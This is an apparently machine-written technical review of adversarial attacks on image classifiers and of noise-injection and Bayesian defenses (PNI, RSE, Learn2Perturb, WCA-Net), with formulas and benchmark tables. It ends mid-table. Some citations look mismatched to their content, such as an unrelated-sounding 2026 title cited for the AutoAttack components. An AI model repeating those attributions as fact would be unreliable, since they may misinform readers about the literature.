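# Learned noise and Bayesian weights in adversarially trained neural networks

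## Adversarial training and networks with random parts

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture's pixels and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest probability. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine its output. In 2013 researchers found that they could make an accurate classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. Adversarial training has held up best of the many defenses proposed since. It trains the network on such altered pictures, making new ones as the weights change.

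Some defenses add randomness to adversarial training. One kind adds random noise to the weights or to the activations (the values that pass from one layer to the next) and learns the strength of the noise during training. Another uses Bayesian neural networks, in which training produces a probability distribution for every weight instead of a single number, and each use of the network draws a new set of weights. Several groups reported that networks with these kinds of randomness beat plain adversarial training by a wide margin. Researchers have since disputed how much of that margin comes from networks that are harder to fool and how much comes from noise that disrupts the attack used to test them.

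### Adversarial examples and the radius

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered picture x′ that is close to the original picture x under some measure of distance and that the network assigns to a class other than the true one. Work on noise defenses nearly always measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), and the limit on that change is the radius, ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8 lets an attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8. Papers write this radius as 8, or as 8/255 or 0.031 when they rescale pixels to lie between 0 and 1.

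The radius only approximates "looks the same to a person", but it makes the task exact, because for a given picture either some x′ within the radius fools the network or none does. The task also depends on what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the architecture, the weights and a full description of the defense. If the defense uses random numbers at test time, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values that will be drawn. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and look at the outputs, or build attacks on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target.

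### One step up the gradient, or many

Training computes how the loss L (a number that is large when the network gives the true class y a low probability) changes with each weight, and moves the weights so as to lower it. An attacker runs the same calculation with the weights w held fixed and the pixels free, and moves the pixels so as to raise the loss. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which takes one step:

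$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x; w), y)\big)$$

The attack moves every pixel value by the full radius, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the loss were exactly linear inside the radius, this would be the best possible attack under a per-pixel limit, because each change would raise the loss in proportion to its size. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so many small changes can together raise the loss substantially.

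Real losses curve. Projected gradient descent, PGD, therefore takes many smaller steps of size β and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \beta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}; w), y)\big)\Big)$$

The operator Π clips the result, so that no value ends up more than ε away from the original picture. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the radius, and a careful tester runs it from several starting points and keeps the worst outcome. (The name says "descent" because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.)

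PGD may not find the worst picture within the radius, because the loss has many separate peaks there. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of pictures. The runs ended at different peaks of nearly the same height, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The evidence is good for the deterministic networks they examined, but it does not automatically carry over to a network whose gradient changes at random from one evaluation to the next.

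Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius. It depends on both the attack and the radius. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same network at radius 8 and measured 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. An attack can miss errors, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true figure, which is the share of pictures that no change within the radius would make the network misclassify. A weak attack overstates that figure.

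### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta; w), y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most for each training picture. The outer minimum is the defense, which searches for weights that keep the loss low despite these changes. Each training step runs a few steps of PGD on a batch of pictures against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered pictures. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization, justifies treating the altered pictures as fixed during the update. Its conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, but the loss on altered pictures still fell steadily.

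Most experiments of this kind use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on it at radius 8, with 7 PGD steps of size 2. The same architecture classified 95.2% of clean test pictures correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training, which also gave it the 45.8% accuracy under attack reported above. Adversarial training is also slower. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with the usual 10 attack steps takes nine times as much computing time as a regular one. Training on FGSM pictures is faster, but Mądry and colleagues found that at this radius the network overfitted to them and had no robustness to PGD.

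*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) compares standard and adversarial training on a ResNet-18, a small, common 18-layer network. The attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. With standard training, accuracy was 94.36% on clean images, 4.86% under attack at radius 2/255 and 0% at 4/255. With adversarial training, accuracy was 84.59% on clean images and 49.12% under attack at 8/255.

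### Networks that draw random numbers

A stochastic network can be written as f(x; w, z), where x is the image, w the learned parameters and z a set of random numbers that the network draws anew on every run, at test time as well as in training. (Ordinary dropout, which randomly silences units during training, is usually turned off at test time, so the deployed network is deterministic.) In a noise-injection defense, z is the noise added to the weights or activations. In a Bayesian neural network, w contains a mean μ and a spread σ for every weight, and each run sets the weight to μ + σz. This shared notation is convenient because the same attacks apply to both.

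Such a network can produce a prediction in two ways. The single-draw rule runs it once and takes the top class:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k f_k(x; w, z), \qquad z \sim q(z)$$

Here f_k is the probability given to class k and q is the distribution of the noise. The averaged prediction runs the network n times, averages the probabilities, and takes the top class of the average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_k(x; w, z_i)$$

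Averaging n outputs takes n times as much computation as producing one. As n grows, the effect of the randomness shrinks, and the averaged network effectively becomes a deterministic function of the picture, which may have its own adversarial examples.

A stochastic network's robust accuracy means little without the scoring rule, because the choice of rule changes the score. Suppose the network classifies an attacked picture correctly in 30% of draws and is about equally confident when right and when wrong. That picture adds 0.3 of a correct answer on average under the single-draw rule, but nothing if the prediction is averaged over many draws. A picture classified correctly in 70% of draws adds 0.7 under the single-draw rule and counts as fully correct after averaging. Athalye and colleagues used a more generous rule in some of their tests, counting an attack as successful only if the network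 misclassified the picture in all ten of ten draws. Under that rule, the 30% picture would count as correct about 97% of the time.

The attacker has to choose the altered picture before the network draws z. *ADV-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), which introduced an adversarially trained Bayesian network, therefore defines the attacker's aim as finding the one change within the radius that maximizes the expected loss over all draws, so that it fools most of the networks that might be drawn.

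### The baseline

Most noise defenses also train on adversarial examples, so their robustness could come from the noise or from the training. The ResNet-18 above went from 0% to 49% at radius 8/255 with adversarial training alone. If someone adds noise to that network, trains it adversarially and reports 49% against 0% for an undefended network, the result shows only that adversarial training works. Isolating the effect of the noise requires a comparison with the same architecture, adversarially trained at the same radius without noise. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) requires any claimed improvement to be a significant gain over the noise-free version of the network, and to persist when the attack accounts for the noise.

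They added this condition because even a fair baseline can mislead if the attack works properly on only one of the two networks. Athalye and colleagues found this with thermometer encoding, a non-random defense that converts each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031, against roughly 47% for adversarial training alone. They reproduced the 80%, but when they wrote an attack suited to the encoding, accuracy fell to 30%, about 17 points below adversarial training alone.

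### Gradient obfuscation

This kind of failure is called gradient obfuscation. A defense obfuscates gradients when it makes them useless or misleading to an attacker, so that attacks such as PGD fail even though adversarial examples exist within the radius. Athalye and colleagues, who introduced the term as a special case of the older "gradient masking", distinguish three causes. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation in the network has no usable derivative, as with thermometer encoding. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defense amounts to an extremely deep computation. Stochastic gradients, which are the concern for noise defenses, arise when the network or its input is random. The gradient from one draw of z is then a poor estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, so part of each PGD step suits only that draw. Averaging the gradient over many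 draws defeats many random defenses. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one in part.

Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of a gradient problem. A defense probably has one if one-step attacks beat multi-step attacks or black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, because in each case the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. The same is true if random guessing inside the radius finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, if a larger radius does not help the attacker, or if an unlimited radius does not bring accuracy to zero. They warned that the list may not catch every case, but later work on noise defenses often relied on it more than that warning allows.

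### Where CIFAR-10 stands now

Most experiments on noise and Bayesian defenses date from 2018 onwards and use small networks, so their results need a benchmark for comparison. The usual one is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores published defenses with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists these as two forms of Auto-PGD, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradients. RobustBench admits only networks with a deterministic forward pass, so it excludes the stochastic networks discussed here but can include their noise-free baselines.

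*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers all 98 RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%. The MeanSparse method of Amini and colleagues has the highest, at 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images. That record dates from 2024, as do the newest models in Bunzel's set.

The 75.28% comes from MeanSparse, which takes a finished, adversarially trained network and replaces values entering an activation function with their average when they lie close to it. The gradient is zero within that band, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the method masks gradients. They tested a ResNet-18 with an attack designed with knowledge of the method. It scored 53.56%, against 51.56% for the unmodified network, so most of the 2.3-point gain remained. The safer reference is the 73.71% scored by the underlying network, a very large one from Bartoldson and colleagues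 that used plain adversarial training on 300 million synthetic pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves that predict accuracy will level off near 90% with more data and computing power. People did no better in their small study, apparently because about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer look like their original class.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports about 55% accuracy under AutoAttack for a mid-sized network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness to attacked ones.

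| Network, CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps | Mądry and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 49.12% | Auto-PGD | Amini and colleagues |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 84.33% | 55.19% | AutoAttack | *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* |
| Mean of 98 RobustBench models | 87.49% | 53.44% | AutoAttack | Bunzel |
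| WideResNet-94-16, synthetic data | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack | Amini and colleagues |
| The same with MeanSparse | 93.63% | 75.28% | AutoAttack | Amini and colleagues |

The attacks differ from row to row, so differences of a point or two aren't meaningful. Adversarial training alone gives a small network trained without extra data between 45% and 50% robust accuracy. A noise defense on a network of that size has to beat that range under an attack that accounts for the noise.

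## Noise with a learned strength: Parametric Noise Injection

Noise added to a network has no effect if it is too weak and ruins accuracy on clean images if it is too strong. The designers of earlier noise layers set its strength by hand. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) made the strength a parameter that is trained together with the weights. The paper reported that this method, PNI, raised the robust accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network by 6.8 points over plain adversarial training, and its clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Gaining both was notable because defenses usually lose clean accuracy when they gain robust accuracy.

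### The noisy layer

PNI works on any tensor (block of numbers) in the network, whether a layer's weights, its activations or the input picture. For a tensor v with N elements, the layer replaces each element on every run with a noisy value:

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Each η_i is a separate Gaussian draw with mean zero. Its standard deviation σ is that of the tensor's own elements, whose mean is μ:

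$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (v_i-\mu)^2}$$

Rakin and colleagues printed this formula without the square, and Popovic and colleagues later copied the error. Deviations from a mean always sum to zero, so the printed version would give σ = 0 for every tensor and therefore no noise. He, Rakin and Fan (2019) left the formula out of *Parametric Noise Injection*, the conference version of the same paper. Their released code, *noise_layer.py*, calls the software library's standard deviation function, so the error seems to be only in the text.

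The noise coefficient α sets the size of the noise relative to the spread of the tensor. It starts at 0.25, which makes the noise a quarter as large as the spread of the weights. By default each layer has one α, so a 20-layer network with about 270,000 parameters gains only 20 more. Because σ scales with the weights, a layer cannot make its noise relatively smaller by scaling up all its weights.

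Take a layer with four weights: 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.5. Their mean is 0 and their squares add up to 0.46, so σ is the square root of 0.115, or about 0.339. With α at 0.25, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.085. Suppose the four draws of η are 0.17, −0.41, 0.10 and 0.34. The layer adds a quarter of each, and the network runs with weights of about 0.24, −0.20, 0.43 and −0.42. The second weight has doubled, while the others have moved by a fifth or less. (The library function divides by N − 1 by default, which gives 0.392 here. The difference vanishes in a layer with thousands of weights.)

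The code samples the noise once per forward pass, so the network applies the same noisy weights to every image in a batch and different ones to the next batch.

### The gradient for α

Training has to work out how the loss changes with α. The draw η counts as a constant in this calculation, so the derivative of each noisy value with respect to α is simply η_i. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde v_i}\,\eta_i$$

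This is the sum of each element's gradient times its noise. Suppose the gradients for the four noisy weights are 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Their products with η are 0.051, 0.041, 0.020 and 0.136, which add up to 0.248. The sum is positive because the noise on this draw moved the weights in directions that raise the loss. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore lowers α from 0.25 to about 0.225.

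Another draw could push α the other way, so what matters is the average over draws. For small α, a second-order expansion of the loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L(v+\alpha\eta)\big] \approx L(v) + \frac{\alpha^2\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial v_i^2}$$

The first-order term averages to zero because the noise has zero mean. The remaining term is positive wherever the loss curves upward on balance, as it does near a minimum. Any noise there raises the expected loss, so α = 0 minimizes it. Rakin and colleagues describe this tendency of α to shrink toward zero as overfitting, since the optimizer fits the training images better without noise.

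Weight decay would make this worse, because it pulls each parameter slightly towards zero at every training step, regardless of the loss. This discourages extreme values in ordinary weights, but applied to α it would only weaken the noise. Rakin and colleagues therefore apply no weight decay to α.

### Training on clean and attacked pictures together

PNI relies on adversarial training to keep α away from zero. Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered pictures x′, but PNI uses a weighted sum of the losses on the clean and the altered version of each picture:

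$$L' = w_c\, L\big(f(x;\, w+\alpha\eta),\, y\big) + w_a\, L\big(f(x';\, w+\alpha\eta),\, y\big)$$

Both factors are 0.5 by default. He and colleagues call this mixed loss the key to training α, and explain that training balances two effects. If α is too large, the noise hurts accuracy on both kinds of picture. If it is too small, the noise no longer regularizes the network (keeps it from overfitting). The loss accounts for the first effect, but it has no term for regularization, so their explanation doesn't show what stops α from shrinking. The pressure against shrinking must come from the loss on the altered pictures. The two factors must also be set by hand, and Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), who retrained PNI in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that the factors need adjusting.

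The altered pictures come from 7 steps of PGD at radius 8/255, run against the noisy network. Each step draws new noise and follows the gradient from that draw alone. Rakin and colleagues also use this single-draw attack for the PGD scores they report for noisy networks. During training, the attack uses the class that the network predicts for the clean picture in place of the true label y. This prevents label leaking, in which the altered picture carries traces of its true label and the network learns to use them. According to *CVPR 2019 PNI*, the notes that accompany the code (He, Rakin and Fan, 2019), adversarial training starts only after the first five epochs (passes through the training set).

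### What keeps the noise alive

Rakin and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with noise on the weights, and varied the training. The baseline is the same network trained adversarially without noise.

| Training of ResNet-20 | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise, ordinary training | 92.11% | 14.08% | 0.00% |
| Weight noise, adversarial training, no noise in the training attack | 71.00% | 26.34% | 18.11% |
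| Weight noise, adversarial training, noise in the training attack | 84.89% | 54.48% | 45.94% |
| No noise, adversarial training | 83.84% | 46.55% | 39.14% |

Ordinary training reduced all twenty coefficients from 0.25 to below 0.01, as the expansion above predicts. The resulting network was almost noise-free and had no robustness.

Adversarial training with a noise-free attack gave a network worse than the baseline on every measure. Nineteen of the coefficients again fell close to zero, but the one for the fifth layer rose to 5.856, making the noise in that layer almost six times as large as the spread of its weights. Rakin and colleagues attribute this to a probable gradient explosion. Another possible explanation is that the attack fits its altered pictures to the noise-free weights, so heavy noise in one layer moves the network far from the one attacked and lowers the loss on those pictures.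 Training can therefore reduce the loss by increasing the noise, without making the network harder to fool.

Training stabilized when the attack also included noise, but the learned noise was very uneven across layers. The first five layers ended with coefficients of 0.146, 0.081, 0.049, 0.097 and 0.771, while the other fifteen were at 0.033 or less. Only the fifth layer's coefficient finished above its starting value.

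The 45.94% is 6.8 points above the baseline. Both figures are low for adversarially trained networks because ResNet-20 has only about one fortieth as many parameters as ResNet-18.

Keeping noise in the attack may not always be enough to stop the learned noise from shrinking. In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) tracked the average noise parameter while they trained a larger ResNet with PNI, and it shrank towards zero over the epochs. They conclude that PNI depends on stopping training at the right epoch. They had an interest in finding this fault because they were proposing a rival noise layer, but fifteen of the twenty layers in the original experiment also had almost no noise.

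PNI can also use more than one α per layer. In the notes to their code, He and colleagues report PGD accuracies of 45.94% with one α per layer, 48.40% with one per output channel, and 49.07% with one per weight. Using one per weight lowers clean accuracy from 84.89% to 80.69% and doubles the number of parameters. This version is close to a Bayesian network, since every weight has its own learned spread.

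### Weights, activations or input

Rakin and colleagues compared six places to inject noise, using adversarial training throughout. They then retested the same trained networks with the noise switched off.

| Place of the noise | Clean, noise on | PGD, noise on | Clean, noise off | PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | 83.84% | 39.14% |
| Weights | 84.89% | 45.94% | 85.48% | 31.45% |
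| Input picture | 85.10% | 43.25% | 84.82% | 34.87% |
| Outputs of each layer | 85.22% | 43.83% | 85.20% | 33.93% |
| Inputs to each layer | 84.66% | 43.63% | 83.97% | 33.53% |
| Weights and outputs | 85.12% | 43.57% | 84.88% | 33.23% |
| Weights and inputs | 84.33% | 43.80% | 84.42% | 33.30% |

Weight noise did best under attack, and the five other placements were within 0.6 points of each other. Combining weight noise with activation noise did worse than weight noise alone. Rakin and colleagues say they can't fully explain the ranking. Their intuition is that weight noise varies each connection separately, while activation noise varies each unit as a whole, much as DropConnect (which randomly removes connections) generalizes dropout.

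The ranking may not hold outside PNI. Dziedzic and Krishnan set the noise strength by hand and found activation noise clearly more robust than weight noise. They attribute this to a network having about ten times as many activation values as weights, and to the activations spreading about ten times as widely, so they can absorb more noise. When they tried to learn the strength of activation noise as PNI does, training usually lowered it too far and the network became much less robust. Activation noise may therefore have come second in the PNI experiments because training set its strength too low.

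### The same network with the noise off

Switching the noise off reduced the PGD accuracy of the weight-noise network from 45.94% to 31.45%, which is 7.7 points below plain adversarial training. The networks with noise in other places also beat this baseline with the noise on and fell below it with the noise off. Weight noise produced both the largest gain and the largest loss.

Clean accuracy hardly changed when the noise was removed, so the network still worked as a classifier. The drop in accuracy under attack means that the weights PNI learned are less robust on their own than those from plain adversarial training. This counts against Rakin and colleagues' preferred explanation, that the noise makes the network more robust by regularizing it. To support that explanation, the supplement to *Parametric Noise Injection* (2019) shows histograms in which first-layer weights lie in a narrower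 range after training with weight noise. But whatever narrowed the range did not add robustness that remained once the noise was removed.

The drop does not prove that the 45.94% overstated the network's robustness. The training loss covers only noisy copies of the network, so nothing trains the noise-free weights to resist attack. A picture that fools the noise-free network might fail against most noisy copies, in which case the noise does make the network more robust. But the noise might equally be obfuscating the gradients, so that PGD misses harmful pictures that still exist. Accuracy would fall in both cases when the noise is turned off, so telling them apart requires an attack that averages gradients over the noise.

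Rakin and colleagues recognized that misleading gradients could make PNI look more robust than it was, but argued that they were not the main source of the gain. They based this on the symptoms of misleading gradients listed by Athalye and colleagues and on PGD runs of up to 100 steps. Popovic and colleagues later attacked PNI networks with averaged gradients and found them less robust than their noise-free baselines.

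### Larger networks and other attacks

Rakin and colleagues repeated the comparison on deeper and wider networks. Weight noise beat plain adversarial training under PGD on all seven networks they tested, but the gain did not change steadily with depth. It was 6.8 points with 20 layers, 1.4 with 32, 7.7 with 44 and 6.2 with 56. Some of this variation may be due to chance. They report a spread over five trials, but not for the clean scores of the noise-free networks, which suggests that they repeated the test and not the training. If so, a spread of 0.1 points does not show how much the results would differ in a second training run.

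Width had a steadier effect. When the number of channels in ResNet-20 was multiplied by 1.5, 2 and 4, the gain from noise fell to 4.7, 3.0 and 3.0 points, compared with 6.8 at the original width. The widest version has about 16 times the parameters of the original and reached 46.1% with plain adversarial training, almost the same as the original with noise. Adding noise and using a larger network therefore seem to be partial substitutes, at least under this attack. With the noise off, accuracy was below the baseline on six of the seven networks, all but the 56-layer one, which reached 41.6% against a baseline of 40.1%.

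On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, there was little room for improvement. The supplement gives 94.75% accuracy under PGD for plain adversarial training and 94.99% with weight noise. With the noise turned off, accuracy fell to 93.81%.

Results under other attacks were mixed. Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack looks for the smallest change to the input that fools the network, measured by Euclidean distance, so a larger average distance means a more robust network. On ResNet-18 the average distance was 2.39 after plain adversarial training and 2.63 with weight noise. On the widest ResNet-20 it was 1.97 for both, although the noisy version had led by 3 points under PGD. In the conference version of the paper, the noisy network was slightly behind, at 1.95. Dziedzic and Krishnan, who used a C&W attack adapted to the noise, also found PNI about as robust as plain adversarial training at most distances.

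ZOO, a black-box attack, estimates the gradient from small changes in the network's output scores. On 200 test pictures, it succeeded nearly 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 adversarially trained without noise. Its success rate was 57.7% with weight noise, 69.6% with activation noise and 50.0% with both. These large drops could come entirely from the noise changing the output between queries, which spoils ZOO's gradient estimates.

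He and colleagues also compare PNI's accuracy under PGD with that of other random defenses. They list 49.1% for PNI, 45.4% for Adv-BNN, 40% for Random Self-Ensemble (which puts hand-set noise before every convolution layer) and 25% for a noise defense based on differential privacy. Each figure comes from a different architecture, so the differences may reflect the network as well as the defense. The only comparison on the same network is with plain adversarial training, which reaches 46.1%, 3 points below PNI.

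## Other noise layers and what keeps their noise from vanishing

Noise with trainable strength tends to shrink, as it did in PNI, and adversarial training only partly prevents this. Other groups have set a fixed strength by hand or added a term to the loss that rewards noise. GradDiv instead addresses the concern that strong noise may still leave the attacker a clear gradient to follow.

### Random Self-Ensemble

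In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) kept the noise from vanishing by fixing its strength instead of learning it. Their method, RSE, adds Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation σ to the input of every convolution layer, which passes small filters over the picture or the previous layer's output. The noise stays on at test time. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, σ was 0.2 before the first layer and 0.1 before each later one. For pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a σ of 0.2 is about 51 of the 255 pixel levels, more than six times the usual attack radius.

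RSE trains on clean pictures only. Its prediction averages the probabilities from 50 draws of the noise, although accuracy stops improving at about 10. The network has to be trained with the noise. When Liu and colleagues added it only at test time to a normally trained VGG-16 network, accuracy on clean pictures fell to about 20%.

RSE's expected loss also contains the curvature term that drives PNI's α towards zero. Because RSE keeps σ fixed, training can reduce that term only by finding weights for which the loss has less curvature.

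Liu and colleagues interpret the term as a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the input. This interpretation is weak because it assumes that the loss is convex and treats a measure of curvature as a measure of slope, even though a steep straight line has no curvature.

They tested RSE with the C&W attack, whose objective they adapted to the noise. The attack's constant c sets how much it favours fooling the network over keeping the change small. At c = 0.03, the noisy VGG-16 kept 86.06% accuracy, against 8.93% without a defense and 47.93% for the best rival in the comparison. At c = 0.2, the noisy network kept 34.75%. None of the rivals used PGD adversarial training, which did slightly better than RSE in a separate comparison but took about ten times as long to train.

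Averaging over 50 draws beat a single draw by about 8 points under weak attacks. It did worse than a single draw once the average distortion passed 0.93, as expected when most draws misclassify the image.

### Learn2Perturb

Jeddi and colleagues kept the strength trainable and added a term to the loss that pushes it up. Their layer adds noise to a feature map, the grid of activations that a convolution layer outputs. Each element a of the map gets its own learned standard deviation θ:

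$$\tilde a = a + \theta\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

In their ResNets they place this noise only at the end of each block of layers, which saves parameters. Unlike PNI's α, θ is an absolute size, so a layer could in principle weaken the noise by scaling up its activations. The training objective is

$$\min_{w,\theta}\; L(w,\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{\tau}\sum_j \sqrt{\theta_j}$$

with γ = 0.0001 and a number τ that grows slowly over the epochs. The square root makes the upward push on each θ equal to γ/(2τ√θ), which is ten times stronger at θ = 0.01 than at θ = 1. Against it stands the cost of noise. If the loss curves by h along an activation, noise of size θ adds about hθ²/2 to the loss. The two forces balance at

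$$\theta = \Big(\frac{\gamma}{2\tau h}\Big)^{2/3}$$

This balance point is always above zero, whereas with γ = 0 it is zero. Jeddi and colleagues also set a floor θ_min and raise any smaller value to it.

They define τ as a harmonic series (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on), which weakens the push over time so that training can settle. Their printed formula divides by zero one epoch after the noise starts, so it presumably has a sign error. If the series starts at 1 when the noise does, τ reaches about 6.4 by the end of the 350 epochs. The balance point then falls to roughly 30% of its initial value if the curvature stays the same. In their plots, the average θ rises and then levels off, unlike the noise in PNI.

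Learn2Perturb uses adversarial training with the same attack strength and mixed loss as PNI. The first 20 epochs run without noise. After that, training alternates between updating the weights and updating the noise parameters θ, holding the other fixed each time.

| Network | Adversarial training, no noise | θ updated by the reward term alone | Full Learn2Perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 50.23% | 51.13% |
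| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 53.30% | 54.84% |
| ResNet-18 (wider) | 43.9% | 53.33% | 56.06% |

These are accuracies under 7-step PGD with a single draw per step. The middle column shows a version in which the classification loss does not affect θ. If all the θ values start equal in that version, they stay equal, which makes the noise a preset schedule. It still gave 11.1 of the 12.0 points gained on ResNet-20 and 9.4 of the 12.2 on ResNet-18. Most of the gain therefore came from having noise of a reasonable size, and only a little from learning where to put it. The full version did keep 2 to 3 points more clean accuracy.

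Jeddi and colleagues also ran PGD with the gradient averaged over 80 draws at each step. Learn2Perturb kept 53.34% accuracy, Adv-BNN 51.19% and PNI 48.65%. Learn2Perturb's drop is under 3 points, if they used the same ResNet-18 as before. But their noise-free baseline of 43.9% is lower than the 49.12% that Amini and colleagues measured on a similar ResNet-18 under a stronger attack. Compared with that higher baseline, Learn2Perturb's lead shrinks from over 9 points to about 4.

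The paper's comparison with other methods on deeper networks is unreliable. It gives the same figure, 54.62% with a spread of 0.06, for both Adv-BNN and Learn2Perturb on three different networks, while another table gives 54.84% for one of those entries. The repeated figure looks like a copying error.

The C&W results show how noise can defeat an attack without making the network much harder to fool. The standard attack finds the smallest change that gets an image misclassified, so the altered image lies just past the decision boundary, and a fresh draw of noise often returns it to the correct class. Against this attack, Learn2Perturb had 83.6% accuracy and the noise-free network had 0%. Raising the attack's κ setting pushes images further past the boundary, and at κ = 5 accuracy fell to 34.8% for Learn2Perturb and 0.8% for PNI.

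### Weight-covariance alignment

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, put all the noise in one place, just before the last layer, and did without adversarial training. The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class i by multiplying a vector of features f(x) by a weight vector w_i. Their network, WCA-Net, first reduces the features to 32 numbers on CIFAR-10 and then adds a noise vector z:

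$$h(x) = W\big(f(x) + z\big) + b, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

PNI and Learn2Perturb draw the noise for each element independently. Here Σ is a full covariance matrix, learned along with the weights, so the noise in different features can be correlated.

The case for this design rests on a short theorem about two classes. With one weight vector w, the score is Gaussian with variance s² = wᵀΣw. The network errs when the score has the wrong sign. Suppose an attack can move the noise-free score by at most Δ. The normal distribution function is nowhere steeper than 1/√(2π), so the attack can raise the probability of error by at most

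$$P(\text{error under attack}) - P(\text{error on clean}) \;\le\; \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\, w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}}$$

More noise along w therefore narrows the gap between clean and attacked accuracy. This leads to the training loss

$$L = L_C - \sum_i \ln\big(w_i^{\top}\Sigma\, w_i\big)$$

where L_C is the ordinary classification loss. As the noise shrinks, the logarithm heads towards minus infinity and the loss grows without limit, so the noise cannot vanish. A penalty on large values in the last layer and in Σ stops it from growing without limit instead. SE-SNN, a related design by Yu and colleagues that also trains on clean pictures, rewards the entropy of the noise distribution. For independent Gaussian noise, entropy is a sum of logarithms of the standard deviations plus a constant, so it acts in much the same way.

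The theorem limits the gap between clean and attacked accuracy, but not the accuracy itself. Suppose a picture's noise-free score is 2 on the correct side, with Δ = 1. If s = 1, the chance of error is 2.3% on the clean picture and 15.9% under attack, a gap of 13.6 points. If s = 4, the chances are 30.9% and 40.1%, so the gap shrinks to 9.3 points but the attacked picture is misclassified far more often. The L_C term is meant to keep accuracy up, but training can reduce it by scaling up the features until the noise is small beside them. That also scales up Δ, and no term in the loss limits Δ.

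Eustratiadis and colleagues report 93.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, as good as the undefended network, and 71.4% under PGD at radius 8/255. The attack averaged each gradient over 50 draws of the noise, since they found that it stopped improving at about 40. Without this averaging, accuracy under PGD was 75.1%. The same network with independent instead of correlated noise scored 55.9%. Averaging the network's prediction over ten draws lowered accuracy under PGD to 68.8%. Adding adversarial training lowered it to 70.4% and cut clean accuracy to 88.1%.

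That last result is suspicious, because adversarial training takes an ordinary ResNet-18 from 0% to about 49% at this radius but added nothing here. PGD may have failed to find images that were useful for training. The attack was also mild. It took 10 steps of a tenth of the radius, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction or a random start had already moved it part of the way.

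Eustratiadis and colleagues then ran two further attacks on the same network.

| Radius (out of 255) | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
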